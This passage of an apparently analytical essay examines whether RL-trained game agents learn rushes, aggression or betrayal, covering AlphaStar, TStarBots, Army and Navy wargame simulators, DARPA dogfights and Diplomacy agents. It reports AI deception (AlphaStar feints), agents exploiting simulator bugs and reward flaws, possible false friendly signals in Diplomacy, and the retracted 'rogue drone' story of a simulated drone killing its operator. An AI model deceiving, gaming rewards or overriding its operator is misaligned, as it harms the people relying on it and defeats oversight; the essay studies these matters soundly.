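The rise and fall of the rush is what one would expect from agents learning the best response to their current opponents. Suppose a rush wins 80% of games against an opponent with no early defence and 20% against one that has prepared, while a slower plan wins half its games against either. If a share q of opponents prepare, the rush wins

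$$0.8(1-q) + 0.2q = 0.8 - 0.6q$$

of its games. This is more than half whenever q is below 0.5. The agent does best by always rushing if 40% of its opponents prepare, and by never rushing if 60% do, although the reward is identical in both cases. The frequency of rushes therefore reveals as much about the opponents' defences as about the agent.

Two results from the later league fit this account. Vinyals and colleagues kept back 17 test strategies, including a cannon rush, and the main agents got better at beating them as training continued, while the main exploiters got worse. Success also depended heavily on the opponent. Among the Protoss agents, the researchers counted around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles (A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A) that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved main agents alone.

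However, the opponents' defences may not have been the only change during the 14-day league. DeepMind gave each agent its own objective, such as beating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit, and adjusted these objectives during training.

It is also hard to tell how much of the early rushing the agents copied from people. Comparing how soon the imitating agent and the agent after RL attacked would help, and the data for a rough comparison already exist. DeepMind released the replays of all 360 games that AlphaStar played online, which include games by the imitating agent, the agent midway through training and the final agent. The game's matchmaking system would complicate the comparison, because it gave the imitating agent weaker opponents, who are probably easier to rush.

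### Agents without human replays

Vinyals and colleagues trained a version of AlphaStar without human data, so it could not have copied any rushes it made from human games. It was a very weak player. On a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, it scored 149, compared with 418 for the game's "very easy" bot, 936 for imitation alone, and 1,540 for the version with every use of human data. The paper reports only a rating for the agent trained without human data and doesn't describe how it played.

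Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) had more success in *TStarBots* by simplifying the game. Their agent TStarBot1 chose from 165 ready-made actions, such as constructing a particular building or sending the troops in one zone to attack another. It learned from scratch by playing the built-in AI, with a reward only for the final result, and came to beat it at all ten difficulty levels, including three at which the built-in AI cheats. TStarBot1 tended to use the Zergling Rush, an early attack with cheap, fast units, and human opponents beat it once they noticed this.

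Among the StarCraft agents, this is the clearest case of RL finding a rush as a means to winning. The agent had no human games to copy and was not rewarded for attacking early. But the designers had made attacking easy. Of the 165 actions, 100 were orders for troops to attack or gather in a zone, chosen with rushes and other attack timings in mind, so random exploration must have produced many attacks from the start. The agent played against the built-in AI, which follows handwritten rules that Vinyals and colleagues had described in 2017 as narrow and easy to exploit. Sun and colleagues partly attribute the agent's reliance on one strategy to this lack of variety. They also built a second agent, TStarBot2, which can rush only because they wrote a rush into its rules.

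Several of the same researchers later tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) first trained an agent to imitate 309,571 human games between Zerg players, then ran a league of one main agent and four exploiters. The league generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. In several repetitions, the main agent settled within a few days on either the Zergling Rush or the Roach Push, another early attack.

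Han and colleagues suspect that the agents hadn't explored enough. To fix this, they trained more exploiters on separate subsets of the human games, each featuring particular units or strategies. The league then produced a much wider range of play. After 57 days and some other changes to the training, the agent beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1.

Copying alone is a poor explanation for this narrowing, because the human games contained slower strategies as well as rushes, and the remedy was to make more use of human games. RL seems to have kept the early attacks and dropped the rest, although confirming this would require a count of the imitating agent's rushes. According to DeepMind, some strategies are easier to improve than others, so simple RL concentrates on those, and the neglected ones then appear even less effective. Rushes are probably among the easier ones because they take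 fewer decisions and produce a result sooner. In Gathering, attacking was the harder skill, and agents with larger networks did more of it. The less developed agents are the ones that rush in StarCraft, perhaps because surviving into a long game is the harder skill there.

The StarCraft agent described in *Learning to Play*, an October 2026 overview of RL in games, is still AlphaStar. Much of the newer work uses language models instead and adds little on whether RL teaches agents to rush. The game manual in *DSGBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, lists "Quick Attack" as a fixed opening, so a model that attacks early there may just be following the manual. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier language-model agents did not learn from their own games in a structured way. That may be slightly too strong, since *SC2Arena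 and StarEvolve* (2025) had already presented a self-improvement framework and a benchmark in which language models can play each other. Such matches could show whether a model rushes more as it learns. But language models have probably been trained on a good deal of human advice about StarCraft, so copying from humans would be even harder to rule out than it was for AlphaStar.

### No ally and no peace

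AlphaStar may have learned a form of deception. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) cite a 2019 article by Piper and report that AlphaStar sends forces to an area as a distraction when no attack is coming there. This works because players can see only the parts of the map near their own units. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than telling the truth, and a feint fits that definition. It isn't betrayal, though, because the two players were never allies. Human players also feint, so AlphaStar may have learned this from replays of their games.

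A match between two players is also zero-sum, so it has no peaceful outcome that both would prefer. An agent that expects to win 60% of the time, for instance, does better to refuse a draw. In the preemption example, both sides did best if neither attacked, and only fear made striking worthwhile. StarCraft has no such peace to give up, so an early attack there can't show whether an agent would abandon one out of fear. The reward also ignores losses in battle, so a win that uses up the agent's whole army still scores 1.

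StarCraft II has team games and matches with more than two sides, in which players could form and break alliances, but AlphaStar and the TStarBot agents trained only for one-on-one play.

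## What do agents trained in military simulators do with their forces?

US Army researchers have turned StarCraft II into a military exercise in which destroying the enemy is only one way to score. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, used the game's map editor to build TigerClaw, a scenario in which a Blue force has to cross a dry river bed (a wadi), overcome a Red force and take control of certain locations. They gave the game's science-fiction units roughly the speeds and weapon ranges of real tanks, infantry and artillery. They also replaced the game's usual scoring, which requires the agent to destroy every enemy building.

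### Points for crossing and points for killing

In TigerClaw, Blue earned 10 points for crossing the wadi and lost 10 for retreating. It also earned 10 points for each Red unit it destroyed and lost 10 for each unit of its own. An unopposed crossing is therefore worth 10 points. If Blue crosses, destroys eight Red units and loses three of its own, it earns

$$10 + (8 \times 10) - (3 \times 10) = 60$$

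*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version in which every unit that crosses earns 10 points. Ten units would then earn 100 points for crossing peacefully, but fighting the same battle afterwards would still add 50.

An agent that stops after crossing misses these extra points, so the reward encourages more destruction than the crossing requires. According to *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022), the reward was meant to encourage the agent to eliminate the enemy while preserving its own units.

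The reward also gives Blue as many points for a kill as it deducts for a loss, so Blue gains from attacking whenever it can expect to destroy more units than it loses. Destroying eight units and losing seven earns 10 points, as much as crossing without a fight. If each loss deducted 30 points, the same exchange would score −130. Goecks and colleagues report that their trained policies would sacrifice units for a higher final reward, which a human commander might not accept. They had included the penalty for losses to discourage this, but found it hard to balance against the other goals. They don't report how often this happened.

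Heavy losses can also come from poor play. The first TigerClaw agent scored slightly better and lost fewer units than a human player who fought ten battles. In the later experiments by Waytowich and colleagues, ordinary RL did much worse than a human demonstration, even after about 112,000 simulated battles. The table gives average results for agents that received an image of the battlefield. The last column is calculated from those averages, using TigerClaw's 10 points per unit.

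| | Blue units lost | Red units destroyed | Points from combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142.0 |
| Ordinary RL | 13.57 | 15.02 | 14.5 |
| RL guided by the demonstration | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102.3 |

The guided agent began its training near the end of the human's recorded battle. As it improved, the researchers moved its starting point back towards the beginning. The guided agent learned to keep its units alive, while the ordinary agent lost almost as many points as it gained. The ordinary agent's losses were therefore a failure under its own reward, and they are weak evidence of how a skilled agent would treat its troops. The human destroyed more of the enemy than either agent did, so the killing here is not specific to RL.

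### An agent that was supposed to defend

Dabholkar and colleagues also tried to get an agent to defend. On a map based on the Army's National Training Center in California, Blue started in a defensive position around Fort Irwin, and Red followed a script to find and destroy Blue. The researchers left out the points for crossing terrain to encourage Blue to stay on the defensive, but Blue learned to go after and eliminate the Red units.

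This looks like a preemptive attack, since Red was coming. But Red attacked in every battle, so the agent never met an enemy that would have stayed at home if Blue did. In the terms of the earlier preemption game, the chance of the rival striking was fixed at 1. The agent also earned points only for kills, and it could only order each group of units to do nothing or to move somewhere and attack any enemy in range on the way. A fairer test would add battles in which Red doesn't advance. If Blue attacked just as often in those, its attacks would not be a response to the threat.

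In one TigerClaw battle that Dabholkar and colleagues followed step by step, the agent killed most of the Red force in the first 100 steps. It then ordered its units to do nothing, even though any surviving Red units were still worth 10 points each.

### Fewer losses and more kills in OpSim

Goecks and colleagues rebuilt TigerClaw in OpSim, a military planning simulator that connects to the Army's command software. There, the agent earned 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and 0.5 for damaging one, and lost the same amounts when its own units were destroyed or damaged. It also lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between it and its destination.

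The distance penalty discourages waiting. An agent 10 km from its destination loses 0.1 points per step, so ten steps of waiting lower its score as much as losing a unit. If it halts to avoid a fight, it keeps losing points at that rate until it moves closer. The reward therefore favours a quick advance even before the agent has earned any points for killing.

The agent trained on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours. The researchers then compared it with a commander that followed rules written by military experts and based on Army doctrine. Across 100 test battles, Blue's average losses were 0.4 units under the RL agent, down from about 4 under the rule-based commander, and Red's were 8.4, up from 5.4. The agent sent its most lethal units, Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, into the fight and kept the vulnerable ones away from the enemy.

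This agent destroyed more enemy forces than the rule-based commander and lost far fewer of its own. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, though, because the experts did not write their rules to maximise the agent's reward. Training the same agent with only the penalties for distance and losses would show how many of the extra kills came from the points for killing.

Some of these agents' apparent skill can also come from errors in the simulator. In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found an agent driving armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. Researchers often find such behaviour only when they examine the finished policy after training. The team points out that RL can therefore help find and fix a simulator's faults. But until someone fixes them, a high score may come from a manoeuvre that would be impossible in a real battle.

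### The Naval Postgraduate School's reward

At the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, researchers use a simpler simulator called Atlatl. Two sides take turns moving units on a board of hexagons. Each unit starts with 100 strength points and leaves the game if its strength falls below 50. The score depends on damage to each side and on who holds the cities.

Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, trained agents with what he calls the Boron reward system:

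$$R = \max(\Delta, 0)\,\frac{S_c}{S_0} + 25I$$

Here Δ is the change in the game score since the previous step, $S_c$ is the agent's current total strength, and $S_0$ is its strength at the start. I is 1 when the game ends and 0 otherwise. The fraction $S_c/S_0$ reduces the reward for any gain made after the agent has lost troops. For example, an agent at half strength that gains 100 points receives a reward of 50.

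However, the formula never subtracts anything for a loss, because it counts a fall in the score as zero. *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon and Goericke, 2021) gives an example of the effect. Its reward was similar but had no bonus at the end, and its game score counted damage to Blue double. Two Blue units faced one Red unit that never moved and fired only at adjacent enemies.

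Blue's best attack is to bring both units next to Red in the same turn. Red fires first and takes 50 strength points from one of them, which lowers the score by 100 but leaves the reward at zero. Blue then destroys Red and gains 100. The final score is 0, but the reward is

$$100 \times \frac{150}{200} = 75$$

If Blue had stayed away, the final score would also have been 0, so the attack achieved nothing by the game's own scoring. But staying away would have earned no training reward, and that reward was the only incentive to attack an enemy that posed no threat at a distance.

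The formula also doesn't penalize losses at the end of the game, when there are no later gains for them to reduce. This is similar to the last round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, after which nobody can retaliate. Black and Darken (2024) say in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* that the 25-point bonus discourages units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn. It's not obvious why this works, because the formula gives the bonus however the agent plays that turn.

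### When agents bypass the enemy

Another experiment by Cannon and Goericke is the most direct test of whether these agents prefer destruction. They added a city to the same kind of battle, varied the points Blue earned for each turn it occupied the city, and trained five agents for each value.

| Value of the city per turn | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | All five destroyed the Red unit and ignored the city |
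| 20 | Three fought Red and also occupied the city, and two went straight to the city |
| 60 | All five bypassed Red and occupied the city |

The weapons, the enemy and the learning algorithm were the same throughout, so the city's value explains why the agents fought when it was worth 0 and left Red alone when it was worth 60. When it was worth 20, the two agents that avoided the fight earned a reward of 180, while the others earned about 240. Cannon and Goericke attribute this to exploration, because the two agents settled on the city early in training and never discovered that attacking first would earn more. Outcome-only training left these two agents more peaceful than their reward favoured.

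In another version, without a city, Red retreated whenever two Blue units came next to it. The most rewarding plan was to follow the retreating unit until it had nowhere safe to go, and then destroy it. Two of five agents came close to the best possible score. Two others never learned to coordinate and approached in single file. The reward came only from damage, so the pursuit isn't evidence that the agents had a taste for destruction.

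The discount factor can change an agent's tactics too. Boron and Darken, whose work Cannon and Goericke set out to repeat, trained three Blue units to fight two Red ones. When the discount factor was above 0.98, all three attacked the stronger Red unit together, then the weaker one. Below 0.98, they split up and attacked both at once to finish sooner.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that attacking together earns 100 points at step 10 and another 100 at step 30, while splitting up earns 90 at step 10 and 90 at step 12, because Blue loses more strength. With γ = 0.99, attacking together is worth 164 and splitting up is worth 161. With γ = 0.95, attacking together is worth 81 and splitting up is worth 103. Both plans destroy the enemy, but the more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, prefers the one that loses less of Blue's strength. In the apple game Gathering, by contrast, patient agents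 attacked more, because the gains from an attack came later.

Black and Darken set the discount factor γ at 0.93, so a reward 30 steps away counted for about 11% of its value. In their version of Atlatl, a side earned 24 points for every phase (one side's turn) in which it controlled the city. It kept control after its unit left, until an enemy unit moved in. A game on a 5-by-5 board lasted 20 phases. Holding the city for the last 15 would earn 360 points, more than destroying three full-strength units. The agents could therefore score well by taking the city and defending it. Black and Darken report average scores without separating city points from combat points, so it's unclear from their results which the agents relied on.

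Their best agents also did poorly on larger boards. They outscored a scripted agent on the three smallest boards, from 3-by-3 to 5-by-5, but on a 12-by-12 board they averaged −909 and the scripted agent averaged 129. Their behavior on the large boards is therefore weak evidence of how a competent agent would behave. In a companion paper, *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024), the same researchers noted that no AI agent at that point generally outperformed humans at wargaming. They eventually want to build an agent that advises military planners, with people still making the decisions.

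### Dogfights without training rules

Air combat is a narrower task than commanding an army, and agents mastered it sooner. In 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16 fighter jets. According to Goecks and colleagues, an agent from the company Heron Systems outperformed those of seven other companies, then won 5–0 against an experienced Air Force pilot flying in a virtual-reality simulator.

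The agent relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, firing as the two aircraft flew towards each other. Air Force rules forbid pilots to make these attacks in training because the aircraft might collide, and the agent's opponent had trained under those rules. The contest had no such rule, and the agent could practise the attack any number of times because a simulated crash kills nobody.

Shooting down the opponent was the point of the contest, so the result isn't evidence that the agent had learned to prefer violence. It is better evidence that RL can find tactics that people avoid for reasons the designers left out of the simulation. An agent can learn to risk collisions if its reward penalizes them no more than any other defeat, even if it doesn't value its own life less than a pilot does.

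DARPA later moved from simulators to real aircraft. In 2022 and 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, including in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents had to follow flight-safety rules that the 2020 contest had omitted. Designers can also restrict an agent's actions. *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics* (Bromley, 2024) limited an agent to actions that a human pilot could realistically carry out. This makes the tactics more useful to pilots, but it still allows dangerous manoeuvres that a pilot could perform.

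The well-known "rogue drone" story from 2023 isn't a result from a trained agent. Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for withholding permission to fire. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. The Air Force had not run the simulation. The imagined reward has a familiar flaw, since it gives points for destroying targets and none for obeying the operator.

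### Could the agents have held back?

An agent can't learn restraint if its simulator gives it no alternative to attacking. The table lists the alternatives available to the main agents.

| Simulator | Holding fire or stopping | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| TigerClaw, as Goecks and colleagues built it | Units fired only when the agent ordered them to | Not available |
| TigerClaw, as Dabholkar and colleagues used it | A group could do nothing, but any move was also an attack | Not available |
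| OpSim | The agent could halt or do nothing, and could move without firing | Not available |
| Atlatl, as Black and Darken used it | A unit could pass its turn | Not available |

All of these agents could hold fire in some way, so their attacks were choices. But none was rewarded for holding fire, and most of their opponents would have kept fighting anyway. The scripted opponent in Atlatl, for example, attacked any enemy next to it, so an agent that tried holding fire there would have learned that it gets shot. None of the agents could propose a ceasefire or accept a surrender, so they could not learn whether either would have worked better for them than fighting on.

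In other wargames, reaching a place matters more than killing. Cannon and Goericke describe an agent for Coral Sea, a wargame that the Australian military uses. In the scenario they discuss, each side has one unit, and Blue must reach the starting position of Red's unit within a set number of rounds. If neither side does anything, Red wins, so waiting is sensible for Red unless Blue advances. They also describe a Chinese team's agent for a game in which both sides try to take a hexagon marked with a flag. In certain positions, handwritten rules replaced the action that the agent's neural network would have chosen. If that agent attacked early, researchers would first have to check whether one of those rules had caused the attack.

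*Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Palma, Santos and Dias, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to board games that simulate historical conflicts, with varied terrain, large maps and several units in one space. These games are more complex than the small Atlatl battles, but they still have only two players, on opposite sides, so an agent has no ally to betray. The same is true of the agents in TigerClaw, OpSim and Atlatl.

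## Do agents trained by self-play cooperate in Diplomacy without talking?

An agent in Diplomacy has six possible allies, so the game can show how self-play affects cooperation. Players in the no-press version can't make promises, and they help each other mainly by supporting each other's units. Paquette and colleagues therefore used support orders to compare their agent, DipNet, before and after reinforcement learning.

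### Support between players in DipNet's games

DipNet first learned to imitate human players. Copies of it then played all seven countries for about a million steps of self-play. The reward was the average of two parts. The first was a form of reward shaping that directly rewarded DipNet for taking supply centres, with 1 point added for each centre gained and 1 deducted for each one lost. The second was given at the end of the game, and was 34 points for a solo win or, in a draw, a share of 34 points in proportion to centres owned.

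Paquette and colleagues measured what share of all support orders went to another player's units, and what share of those supports were effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without them. The last column of the table is the product of the two shares.

| | Support orders given to other players | Share of these that were effective | Effective supports for others per 1,000 support orders |
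|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with negotiation | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34.0 |
| Humans, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |

After self-play, DipNet supported other players more often, but each support was about half as likely to make a difference, so effective support fell by roughly a third overall. Paquette and colleagues compare this to how simple RL methods fail to learn cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and suggest trying methods such as LOLA, which take the opponent's learning into account.

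These figures show weaker cooperation, but they don't show betrayal, because neither measure counts hostile acts. A support order also has to match the other player's exact move, so two agents that would both gain from cooperating can fail because one guessed wrong. Players give some supports only to signal friendship, not to affect a battle. This is probably why the human no-press players had a lower effective share than the imitating DipNet, although they helped each other more.

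However, the self-play agents were dangerous opponents. When one imitation-trained DipNet agent played against six copies of the self-play agent, it won 6.2% of games and lost all its units and centres in 52.1%. With the roles reversed, the single self-play agent won 14.0% and lost everything in 39.6%. These results don't show whether the agents betrayed players who were helping them.

### Conflict between neighbours

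DeepMind's *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) measures aggression more directly. It counts two players as being in conflict on a turn if either one intrudes on the other. A player intrudes by ordering a unit into a province that the other's unit occupies, entering or staying in the other's supply centre, or successfully helping someone else to do so. The "peace proportion" is the share of pairs not in conflict, among pairs close enough to intrude.

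These agents also started by imitating people. In each position, the training method sampled 16 possible sets of orders for a player, tested them against two samples of what the others might do, and picked the set with the highest estimated value. The network then learned to predict these choices, and the process repeated. This produced much stronger agents than DipNet. With the best version of the method, a single agent scored 19.4% against six copies of DipNet trained by imitation, while a single DipNet scored 0.8% against six of the new agents. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each.

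Training reduced the peace proportion. Because the agents began as imitators, this is good evidence that self-play added conflict beyond what they had copied from people. The agents also gave less support to other players' units that were holding and more to those that were moving. They still cooperated, but more of their cooperation went into advances, many of them presumably against a third player.

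Anthony and colleagues also checked whether conflict between two players in one turn predicted conflict in the next. This link stayed about as strong as before training under their own method, but weakened considerably under A2C, the RL algorithm that Paquette and colleagues had used. The weakening suggests that relations between players became less stable. The A2C agents supported others less often than the imitating agents did, but more of their supports matched what the other player ordered. This looks like the reverse of the DipNet result, but Anthony and colleagues measured support differently. They counted supports as a share of all orders, and treated a support as successful if it matched the other player's order, even if it made no difference to the battle.

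The peace proportion is a limited measure of betrayal because it doesn't identify who attacked first, and two players can be at peace without ever having helped each other. The reward may also explain some of the extra conflict. A win was worth 1, but from the third game year onwards, each game had a 5% chance per year of ending in a forced draw. In a draw, each player's reward was its share of the centres, so each centre taken from a neighbour added about 0.03.

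### How the scoring of draws changes incentives

Human players commonly score draws either by equal shares or by sum of squares, which gives player i, who owns $C_i$ centres, a score of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, survive with 12, 10, 9 and 3 centres, and the game is about to end in a draw. The table gives B's score for several things it could do before the draw.

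| B's action before the draw | Centres of A, B, C and D | B's score, equal shares | B's score, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 10, 9, 3 | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| Eliminates D with A and C, each taking one centre | 13, 11, 10, 0 | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| Takes one centre from D | 12, 11, 9, 2 | 25.0% | 34.6% |
| Takes three centres from A | 9, 13, 9, 3 | 25.0% | 49.7% |

Under equal shares, B's best target is again the weakest player, D. Under sum of squares, B gains about one percentage point by eliminating D and almost 20 by taking three centres from A. If A is B's long-standing ally and can't retaliate before the draw, the sum-of-squares rule rewards B for betraying A, but the equal-shares rule doesn't.

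DipNet and DeepMind's agents trained with draws scored in proportion to the centres each player held. DORA and Diplodocus, discussed below, trained with sum-of-squares scoring. Under both systems, an agent could gain by taking a centre from an ally just before a draw.

Neither scoring nor RL explains every attack that looks greedy. SearchBot, an agent from Meta (then Facebook), combines an imitation policy with a search over the current turn's orders and uses no RL. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that SearchBot played anonymously in 116 online games and ranked in the top 2% of players. Most of those games used equal-shares scoring, but SearchBot judged positions by sum-of-squares scoring. Its average score was 26.6% under each game's own rules, and would have been 30.9% if every game had used sum of squares.

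When one player was close to a solo win, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed to help stop the leader. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed one such game, blamed the agent's greed and suggested that the researchers look at its reward. But under either scoring rule, a rival's solo win leaves everyone else with nothing, so these attacks were mistakes by SearchBot's own scoring. Gray and colleagues found that in some of these positions the search hadn't included any orders that could have prevented the loss. They also suspect that SearchBot was trained on too few endgames and couldn't predict well enough how others would react to an attack.

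### DORA and incompatible equilibria

DORA was the first agent to learn seven-player no-press Diplomacy without any human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained it by self-play, with no intermediate rewards. It uses two neural networks, one that proposes orders and one that estimates the value of a position for each player. In each turn of a training game, the algorithm does the following:

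1. The proposal network samples 250 sets of orders for each player, and the algorithm keeps the 50 most likely.
2. The algorithm approximates an equilibrium for that one turn. It simulates the turn many times, each time giving more weight to orders that would have done better against what the others played.
3. It looks for good orders that the network missed, by taking orders already in the equilibrium and changing those of a few neighbouring units. If a change does clearly better, the algorithm adds it and computes the equilibrium again.
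4. DORA plays its part of the equilibrium, apart from occasional random exploration. The proposal network learns to predict the equilibrium, and the value network learns what it is worth.

The update to the value of a position s is

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_a \sigma(a)\,V(s_a)\Big)$$

Here σ(a) is the probability that the players together choose the orders a, $s_a$ is the position that results, r(s) is any reward, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

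In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%, after a correction for luck. The seven-player results depended heavily on who the other players were. In the table, equal players would again score 14.3%.

| Other agent | One DORA against six of them | One of them against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet, imitation only | 22.8% | 0.0% |
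| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Agent that began with human games, then self-play | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% | 3.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to incompatible equilibria. Suppose that two allies each have a unit next to a province that a third player defends with one unit. One ally has to move in while the other supports the move. Either ally can take either role, so "the northern unit moves" and "the southern unit moves" are both equilibria. But if the northern player follows the first convention and the southern player follows the second, both units move without support and the attack fails, even though either convention would have worked if both players had followed it.

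The second DORA is the best evidence for this explanation. It had the same algorithm and reward as the first, also used no human data, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Yet each agent did badly among copies of the other. DORA's poor score among human-like agents therefore doesn't imply that it was more hostile than they were. The very poor result of a single outsider among six DORAs doesn't imply this either, since the six may have cooperated better with each other because they shared the same conventions.

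Training agents on human games first helped, but further self-play reduced the benefit. The best of these agents scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. The researchers reached even these scores only by having the original policy, trained on human games, keep proposing the moves during training games.

Bakhtin and colleagues report DORA's scores but not how often it attacked or betrayed other players, so no published measure shows it to be more aggressive than agents trained on human games. Researchers could settle the question by calculating the peace proportion from its game logs. The closest evidence is the opinion of three expert players who later reviewed DORA's games against people. All three criticised it for attacking unwisely. One described how DORA, playing as France, attacked its only ally, Italy. Another thought it attacked too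 many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. The first expert also thought DORA failed to allow for human vindictiveness. Self-play might explain this, if copies of DORA rarely took revenge when it would hurt their own position.

### Diplodocus and the penalty for unusual play

DORA's creators and several colleagues then built Diplodocus, which uses human games throughout its training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced DORA's search for an equilibrium with one in which each player maximises

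$$u(\pi) - \lambda\,D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here u(π) is the expected value of playing policy π, and the second term is the usual human-regularised penalty, with weight λ and human policy τ. If the other players' behaviour is fixed and action a has expected value Q(a), the best policy chooses a with a probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose an agent can either support a neighbour or attack it, and human players in this position support the neighbour 90% of the time. Attacking has an expected score of 0.30, and supporting has one of 0.25.

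| λ | Chance that the agent attacks |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% |

With λ = 0.1, attacking must be worth about 0.22 more than supporting for the agent to choose it half the time. With λ = 0.01, an advantage of 0.022 is enough. The penalty applies to unusual play, whether or not it harms anyone. If people attacked in 90% of such positions, the same formula would push the agent towards attacking.

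Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, which differ in how closely some of the simulated players stuck to human play during training. In real games, either version models the other players as having a λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. From the second turn on, it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to maximise its score. Human data therefore affects its play mainly through the orders it considers, its predictions of the other players, and its estimates of the value of positions.

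### The tournament and the experts' opinions

The researchers tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which country it had. One agent, BRBot, had trained to score as highly as possible against a policy that imitates people, with no penalty on its own play. The ranks below use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of opponents, and cover the 43 participants with at least five games.

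| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. They do put it at the level of experts. Games ended at random from 1909 onwards, and nobody knew the final year in advance, so players couldn't time a betrayal for a known last turn. (The contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early by mistake.)

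The three experts each reviewed seven games by every agent, without knowing which agent was which. All of them chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which one and why. The first preferred Diplodocus-Low, partly because it was predictable about when it would change alliances, and thought Diplodocus-High was "very much in it for itself". The second thought Diplodocus-High cooperated very well in one game, noting that it let weak allies survive while its units stood next to centres it could have taken, but rated Diplodocus-Low's cooperation as poor. The third thought both cooperated well.

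The experts rated BRBot lower as a partner. The first found that it signalled friendship to every other player at once but was inclined to betray them when it had the chance. The other two mostly saw clumsy cooperation, including random supports and supports that gave a partner the upper hand. An agent that maximises its score against human-like players might well learn to make friendly signals that it won't honour, but we can't tell from these reviews whether BRBot did so or just coordinated poorly. The experts also gave overall impressions rather than counts of betrayals, and each saw different games.

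### Zijlstra's games against Diplodocus

Markus Zijlstra, whose recollections Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, describes Diplodocus as a bolder player than the experts' reviews do. He says it often gave up areas that people would defend and pushed into territory that was easier to hold. In one game as England, it abandoned its whole homeland, although players can build new units only in their home centres. It later fought its way back in and finished in a very strong position. Sum-of-squares scoring counts a centre equally wherever it is, so trading a weak position at home for a safer one abroad can make sense. The plan was risky and aggressive, but it didn't require betraying anybody.

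Germany usually relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it built fleets early and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weakly defended. The attack depended on peace with France, and most French players didn't attack, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. Zijlstra describes the opening as a strong pitch for an alliance with France, and has since adopted a milder version of it.

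The closest example to betrayal is the game in which Diplodocus, as Italy, supported Zijlstra's Austrian units and then attacked him. Zijlstra doesn't say how long the two worked together or whether he supported Italy's units in return, so it's unclear whether they had established the mutual help that Niculae and colleagues require before they count a betrayal.

Diplodocus may have supported Austria without planning to deceive Zijlstra. It computes its orders afresh each turn and searches only one turn ahead, so it could have supported Austria while that looked best, then attacked when Zijlstra left himself exposed. The first expert noticed that Diplodocus-Low also seemed to reassess its alliances every turn, and sometimes undid its own work in building them. But the value network estimates how a position will turn out many turns later, so it might have learned to rate positions with a trusting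 neighbour more highly because such a neighbour is easier to attack.

Dharna and colleagues point out that Diplodocus found these risky strategies despite training on human games. They attribute this to RL, which favours a high average score, while people often give more weight to the worst outcome. This explanation is plausible for the abandoned homeland and the German fleets, which Zijlstra says experienced players learn to avoid. It is less convincing for the attack on Austria, since human players also make friendly signals before they attack. Zijlstra would also be less likely to recall games where Diplodocus kept the peace.

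## Do agents keep agreements when breaking them would win?

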